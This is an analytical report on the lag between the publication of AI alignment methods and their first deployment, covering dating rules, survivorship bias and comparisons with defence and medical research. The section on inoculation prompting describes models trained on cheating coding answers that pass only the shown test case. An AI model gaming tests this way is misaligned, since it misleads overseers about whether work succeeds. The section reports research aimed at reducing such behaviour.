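The table shows how much the dating rule matters for four methods. It gives each method's lag in calendar months, measured both from its own paper and from the 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues. A negative lag means the release came before the paper.

| Method | Paper | First documented deployment | Lag from own paper | Lag from June 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
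| RLHF | June 2017 | InstructGPT, January 2022 | 55 | 55 |
| Constitutional AI | December 2022 | Claude, March 2023 | 3 | 69 |
| DPO | May 2023 | Mixtral Instruct, December 2023 | 7 | 78 |
| Deliberative alignment | December 2024 | o1-preview, September 2024 | −3 | 87 |
| **Median** | | | **5** | **73.5** |

If the lineage counts once, the only entry is RLHF's lag of 55 months. The typical lag is therefore five months under variant dating, about six years under parent dating, and about four and a half years if the lineage counts once.

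### Checking the dates

Meta released Llama 3, the best-known early model trained with DPO, eleven months after the DPO paper, but it was not the first. Mistral AI's *Mixtral of experts* (2023) announced a chat model, Mixtral 8x7B Instruct, on 11 December 2023 and named DPO as part of its training. The company published the weights and was already serving Mixtral through one of its commercial endpoints. Lambert omits Mixtral from a short list of models that used DPO, so an analyst working from that list would skip from research models such as Zephyr to Llama 3.

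Mixtral's seven-month lag is closer to six and a half months when counted in days, because the DPO paper came out at the end of May. The lag includes the time other developers needed to find settings that worked, although Rafailov and colleagues had reported good results with virtually no tuning.

For deliberative alignment, the table uses o1-preview instead of the full o1. The launch announcement, OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), briefly mentioned teaching the model OpenAI's safety rules and how to reason about them. Counting that description as the first publication changes the lag from −3 months to zero. The median lag is five months either way.

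The three-month lag for Claude may be slightly too long. Anthropic said at the launch that Quora had offered Claude to users through its chat app, Poe, so some of the public may have had access before 14 March. By then, according to Anthropic's later account of the constitution, Claude was also using an updated set of principles instead of the paper's. This changed the specification but not the method, so the lag still starts from the paper's date.

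The 55-month lag for RLHF holds only if InstructGPT's looser training method counts as RLHF. The lag would be 43 months if the demonstration-only version that OpenAI deployed in January 2021 counted, and 65 months under the strict definition, which dates adoption to text-davinci-003. Scale's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?* calls text-davinci-003 a true RLHF model, and Scale was in a position to know because it supplied the human feedback.

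Scale's tests suggest that the difference between the two InstructGPT models was substantial. Given the same prompts, text-davinci-003 wrote about 65% more than text-davinci-002 and was much better at writing rhyming poems. OpenAI may have changed other things between the two models, so the tests don't show that reinforcement learning caused the improvement.

Moving RLHF's deployment date to November 2022 changes neither median in the table, because RLHF still has the longest lag in one column and the shortest in the other. It adds ten months to the lag when the lineage is counted once, because that result depends only on this date. Using Llama 3 and the full o1 instead of Mixtral and o1-preview would give medians of 7 and 75.5 months. These corrections are worth making, but they are small compared with the 68.5-month gap between the two dating rules.

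### Inoculation prompting

A more recent method provides a useful check because it has no obvious connection with RLHF. *Inoculation Prompting* (October 2025) deals with training data that contains behaviour the developers don't want. They add an instruction asking for that behaviour to the training prompts, then leave the instruction out when people use the model. Ideally, the model learns to produce the behaviour only when asked.

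In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned a small open model, Qwen 2 7B, only on cheating answers to coding problems, which passed the test case shown in the prompt but failed the others. Training with an instruction that encouraged this kind of cheating produced a model that cheated less and solved more problems correctly than one trained without the instruction. Four instructions unrelated to cheating worked much worse, so adding text to the prompt does not by itself explain the result.

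*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that Anthropic's risk reports describe using the method to train Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February 2026, which gives a lag of four months. The paper also notes that MacDiarmid et al. had applied the technique in production reinforcement learning in 2025, so an earlier Claude model might have used it, which would make the lag shorter. The paper cites evidence that inoculation only partly protects against cheating during reinforcement learning, but a developer can still adopt a method with limited effectiveness.

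The earlier method most similar to inoculation prompting may be *control codes*, labels that a 2019 paper added to training text so that users could steer a language model's output. Measuring from 2019 would increase the lag from four months to more than six years. But similarity alone doesn't show that inoculation prompting came from control codes, so this report treats them as separate proposals.

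The original method already has several variants. One mixes in clean examples, another ties the instruction to a password that developers can block once the model is in use, and *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* replaces the instruction with a newly trained word. If a company ships one of these, analysts will have to choose whether to measure the lag from the original proposal in 2025 or from the variant in 2026. The choice will hardly matter at first, but the lag measured from the original will grow with each later release.

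Adding this case, and applying the earlier verdict that deliberative alignment is a new proposal, changes the medians a good deal:

| Dataset | Variant dating | Parent dating | Each lineage once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four methods, all traced to 2017 | 5 | 73.5 | 55 |
| Deliberative alignment as a separate proposal | 5 | 62 | 26 |
| Inoculation prompting added | 4 | 55 | 4 |

The 26 months in the middle row is the midpoint between lags of 55 and −3 months, so it isn't close to the lag of either lineage. Adding one more method reduces it to four months. Variant dating looks much steadier, but only because most of its lags are short, which may be due to how the cases were selected for the table.

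### Counting the same years several times

In the first table, the four lags from June 2017 add up to 289 months. Each includes the 55 months between the RLHF paper and InstructGPT, so 220 of the 289 months are the same period counted four times.

The parent median looks better supported than it is because its four lags share a starting date. If an analyst decided that RLHF for language models began in September 2019, all four lags would shrink by 27 months, and the median would fall from 73.5 to 46.5 months. If each lag had its own starting date, correcting one would change the median much less. An error bar that treats the lags as four independent observations is therefore too narrow.

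Popular parents also have more influence on the measured lag over time. A model released in December 2026 using RLHF would add a lag of 114 months, even if its developer chose the method immediately. Counting the lineage once avoids this but leaves very little data, as the drop from 26 to 4 shows.

### Papers that wait for the product

OpenAI controlled both dates in the deliberative alignment row. It could have made the lag positive by publishing the method before o1-preview, or made it −15 months by waiting another year to publish, without changing how long the method took to develop.

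Anthropic was likewise both the inventor and the first known user of Constitutional AI. Only DPO's seven-month lag clearly measures how long a public idea took to reach a different organization. That row is therefore more useful than the other two to an outside researcher who wants to know how quickly a company might pick up a new paper.

The distortion could be large. If OpenAI and Anthropic had each worked out their method a year before publishing it, the lag measured from invention would be 9 months for deliberative alignment and 15 for Constitutional AI. The variant median would rise from 5 months to 12 with the same release dates. Companies rarely publish when they first had an idea, so the analyst usually can't make this correction. Marking the rows where the same company invented and deployed the method at least lets readers see the problem.

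### Ideas that never reached users

The first table lists only deployed methods, so it contains no failures. It omits the three 2018 proposals for helping human judges and SLiC-HF, DPO's less successful contemporary.

Suppose none of these four methods has reached users by December 2026. At that point, 103 months have passed since debate was proposed, 98 since iterated amplification, 97 since recursive reward modelling and 43 since SLiC-HF. Leaving the methods out treats them as if they had never existed, but recording these figures as final lags would also be wrong, because the methods still haven't reached users.

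Medical researchers have the same difficulty when a trial ends with some patients still alive. They commonly use the Kaplan–Meier method, which tracks the share of cases still waiting and removes a case once nobody can observe it any longer. Together with the four variant lags, the four undeployed proposals make a set of eight. Three reach users within seven months, which leaves five eighths waiting. SLiC-HF leaves the calculation at 43 months because its later history is unknown. Of the four that remain, RLHF reaches users at 55 months, so the share still waiting becomes

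$$\frac{5}{8} \times \frac{3}{4} \approx 0.47$$

The median is when this share first falls below one half. It is now 55 months, compared with five months when the table included only successes.

These four failures are hand-picked, so the new median is no more reliable than the old one as an estimate of how long alignment research takes. A proper sample would start from a list of proposals compiled without knowing which had succeeded, such as every alignment paper at a particular conference in 2018. But the calculation shows how large an error leaving out failures can cause.

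### A false trend in either direction

In order of paper date, the variant lags fall from 55 months for the 2017 paper to 3, 7, −3 and 4 months for the papers from 2022 onwards, which makes developers appear to have become more than ten times faster at adopting new methods. Parent dating gives the opposite trend for the first four of these releases, with lags rising from 55 months to 69, 78 and 87.

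All four lags start in June 2017, so the lag must rise with each later release, however quickly its developer worked.

The falling trend is harder to dismiss, but much of it could come from the limited time available to observe recent methods. By December 2026, a method published in October 2025 could have a lag of at most 14 months, so recent methods either show short lags or are missing from the table. If inoculation prompting had taken as long as RLHF to be adopted, it would not enter the table until May 2030.

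An invented example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose that every year, half of all proposals take 6 months to reach users and the other half take 60. In December 2026, an analyst averages the lags of the proposals that have reached users. All the proposals from 2020 have done so, and their average lag is 33 months. Only the faster half of those from 2024 have, so their average is 6 months. Adoption appears to have become more than five times faster, although the true mix of lags is the same in both years.

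A fairer comparison would give every proposal the same amount of time to reach users, whether it was published in 2017 or 2025. The analyst could calculate what share of each year's proposals reached users within 14 months of publication, including in the total those that never did. This ignores what happened to older proposals after 14 months.

Some of the acceleration is probably real. OpenAI did not open its API until June 2020, so it had no language-model product that could use RLHF for the first 36 months of the method's 55-month lag. By 2023, several companies were selling access to chat models and could use a new training method in their next release. The 19 months after the API opened are still longer than any of the later variant lags. However, five successful methods are too few to show how much of the difference is due to companies already having products that could use a new method.

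### Two studies of basic research

The US Department of Defense faced a similar problem in the 1960s, when it studied the origins of 20 weapons systems to find out whether its research spending had paid off. Sherwin and Isenson reported the results in *Project Hindsight* (1967). Teams looked back about 20 years for the contributions that had made each system better than its predecessor. They found 710, of which 91% were technology and 9% science. Undirected basic research accounted for only 0.3%.

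*Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science* (1968), usually called TRACES, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. The Illinois Institute of Technology's research institute did the study for the National Science Foundation. It traced five innovations, including the contraceptive pill and the video tape recorder, back about 50 years and found that around 70% of the key events came from research with no practical mission.

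The longer look-back explains much of the difference between the two studies' results, though probably not all of it. In TRACES, research without a practical mission peaked between 20 and 30 years before the innovation, so a study with a 20-year limit would have missed the peak. But the two studies chose different kinds of innovation, and Hindsight looked specifically for improvements over an earlier weapon, which favours recent engineering. Each study's result also suited its sponsor.

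Analysts can disagree in the same way about Mixtral Instruct, depending on how far back they look from December 2023. An analyst who looks back two years finds the DPO paper and concludes that the company was using new research. Looking back five years adds the 2019 experiments that brought RLHF to language models, and looking back seven adds the 2017 paper. Looking back just over seventy years adds the 1952 paper on paired comparisons, from which DPO takes its formula for people's choices. Each list of contributions is accurate, but each gives a different impression of how old the important ideas were.

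### What medical lags measure

Medicine has a much larger literature on the delay between research and use, and its best-known figures also depend on the starting point chosen. *Life Cycle of Translational Research for Medical Interventions* (Contopoulos-Ioannidis et al., 2008) studied treatments whose claimed benefits had appeared in very highly cited clinical papers between 1990 and 2004. The median time from the earliest publication or patent describing how to prepare, isolate or synthesize the treatment to the first highly cited clinical paper was 24 years.

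Measuring a treatment's lag from the first description of the substance is like parent dating. Someone may have made the compound for another purpose, decades before anyone thought of the use it became known for. The lag then includes years when no doctor could have adopted the treatment, just as Mixtral's 78 months include almost six years when DPO did not exist.

The study's end point, a highly cited paper, needs the same care because it can appear before or after doctors start using a treatment widely. The study also sampled only treatments that attracted a great deal of attention, so its results don't show how long a typical laboratory discovery takes to reach patients, or how many never do. Within this sample, the median lag was 24 years overall, but it was 17 years for treatments whose claimed benefits later studies did not contradict or weaken, and 44 years for the others.

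In *The answer is 17 years, what is the question*, Morris, Wooding and Grant (2011) reviewed 23 papers that had measured lags in health research and compared what each had counted, rather than choosing one starting point. Several papers reported an average of 17 years, but they had measured different parts of the process, so their agreement was partly a coincidence. People often quote the 17-year figure as if it were a known constant of medical research.

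Few of the 23 papers were comparable, and Morris and his co-authors concluded that the existing figures were of limited use to people trying to shorten the delays. They wanted researchers to agree on definitions and measures before collecting more data. The alignment literature is small and recent, and most of its papers carry an exact date, so it would be fairly easy to record lags consistently from now on.

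### A procedure for recording lags

The following procedure needs two people, a spreadsheet and access to developers' published documents.

1. Choose a closing date for the study and draw up a list of proposals without checking which ones reached users.
2. Fix and publish each proposal's core, with a narrower and a broader version, before looking at any deployed model.
3. Record several dates for each proposal: the first public description, the first working demonstration, the first release known to have used it, and the day the developer disclosed that use. Mark a proposal with no known release as still waiting on the closing date.
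4. Give two people the same documents and ask them to judge separately whether each deployed method descends from the proposal. Don't show them the lags.
5. Calculate the lag for every combination of dates and verdicts that the evidence supports, then report the shortest and longest.

The judges will sometimes agree by luck. Suppose they consider 20 methods, each accepts half of them as descendants, and they agree on 16. Independent guesses would agree half the time on average, so the analyst can correct for chance with Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement:

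$$\kappa = \frac{0.80 - 0.50}{1 - 0.50} = 0.60$$

An agreement score of 1 would mean perfect agreement, and 0 would mean agreement no better than chance. For the four methods in dispute, the analyst should keep both verdicts and calculate the lag under each. Making the judges settle on one answer would simplify the data but hide the disagreement that the range of lags is supposed to show.

Recording the disclosure date in a separate column helps when developers are secretive. A study that closed before OpenAI explained how it trained text-davinci-002 would probably have recorded the wrong method. With the disclosure date, a later analyst can see which entries rested on a developer's own account and which on an assumption.

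The evidence for the five methods already supports these ranges, measured from each method's own proposal:

| Method | Range in months | What the range depends on |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | 28 to 65 | Starting in June 2017 or September 2019; ending in January or November 2022 |
| Constitutional AI | 3 or less | Whether people who used Claude before its public launch count |
| DPO | 5 to 7 | Whether Zephyr, an open research model, counts as a release to users |
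| Deliberative alignment | −3 to 0 | Whether OpenAI's brief description in September 2024 counts as publication |
| Inoculation prompting | 4 or less | Whether an earlier Claude model used it |

The range for RLHF is wider than the sum of all the other lags. Someone who needs a single figure can choose the combination that fits their decision, but should report the range with it.

### An estimate of eighteen months

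In the widely read LessWrong post *AGI Timelines Are Mostly Not Strategically Relevant To Alignment*, the alignment researcher johnswentworth (2022) guesses at this delay. The post estimates that implementing, testing and deploying the current best alignment idea would take about 18 months, and probably under six months in reality. It argues that if artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, is more than about 18 months away, alignment researchers should work on better foundations and better ideas. It adds that whether AGI arrives in 10 years or 100 would make little difference to that choice.

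When asked for his reasoning, johnswentworth replied that relatively complicated software projects generally take this long, and that a competent team that needs longer has usually run into an unsolved research problem. In the same discussion, he described 18 months as an upper bound.

Under variant dating, the estimate holds for four of the five methods in the table. Constitutional AI, DPO, deliberative alignment and inoculation prompting all reached users within 18 months of publication, and all but DPO did so within six. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the table includes only methods that reached users, and a method published in October 2025 could hardly have missed the 18-month limit yet. Time since publication is also a poor measure of time spent on implementation, which may have begun long before the paper appeared.

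RLHF took at least 28 months, even with the most favourable dates. That doesn't refute the estimate, because it makes an exception for unsolved research problems, and the years after 2017 included research on how to make the method work with language. But the exception makes the estimate hard to test, since an observer can explain any long delay by saying that the idea wasn't ready. To test the estimate properly, someone would have to decide which ideas are ready to deploy before measuring how long their adoption takes.

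Lags of 69 to 87 months, measured from the parent method, don't refute the estimate either, because nobody spent those years trying to implement DPO or Constitutional AI. The estimate concerns a finished recipe, so the right comparison is the lag measured from the variant.

The advice in the post depends on a different lag, the time a new line of work takes to reach users, because researchers who follow the advice will start looking for better ideas. For RLHF that lag was between 28 and 65 months, and some proposals from 2018 may still be waiting. When a commenter asked what would change if deployment took five years, johnswentworth agreed that uncertainty about AGI arriving on roughly that timescale would then matter. RLHF's 55 months are close to five years. So a researcher who expects AGI in four years can't infer from an 18-month estimate that there is time to begin something new, even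 if the engineering does take 18 months.
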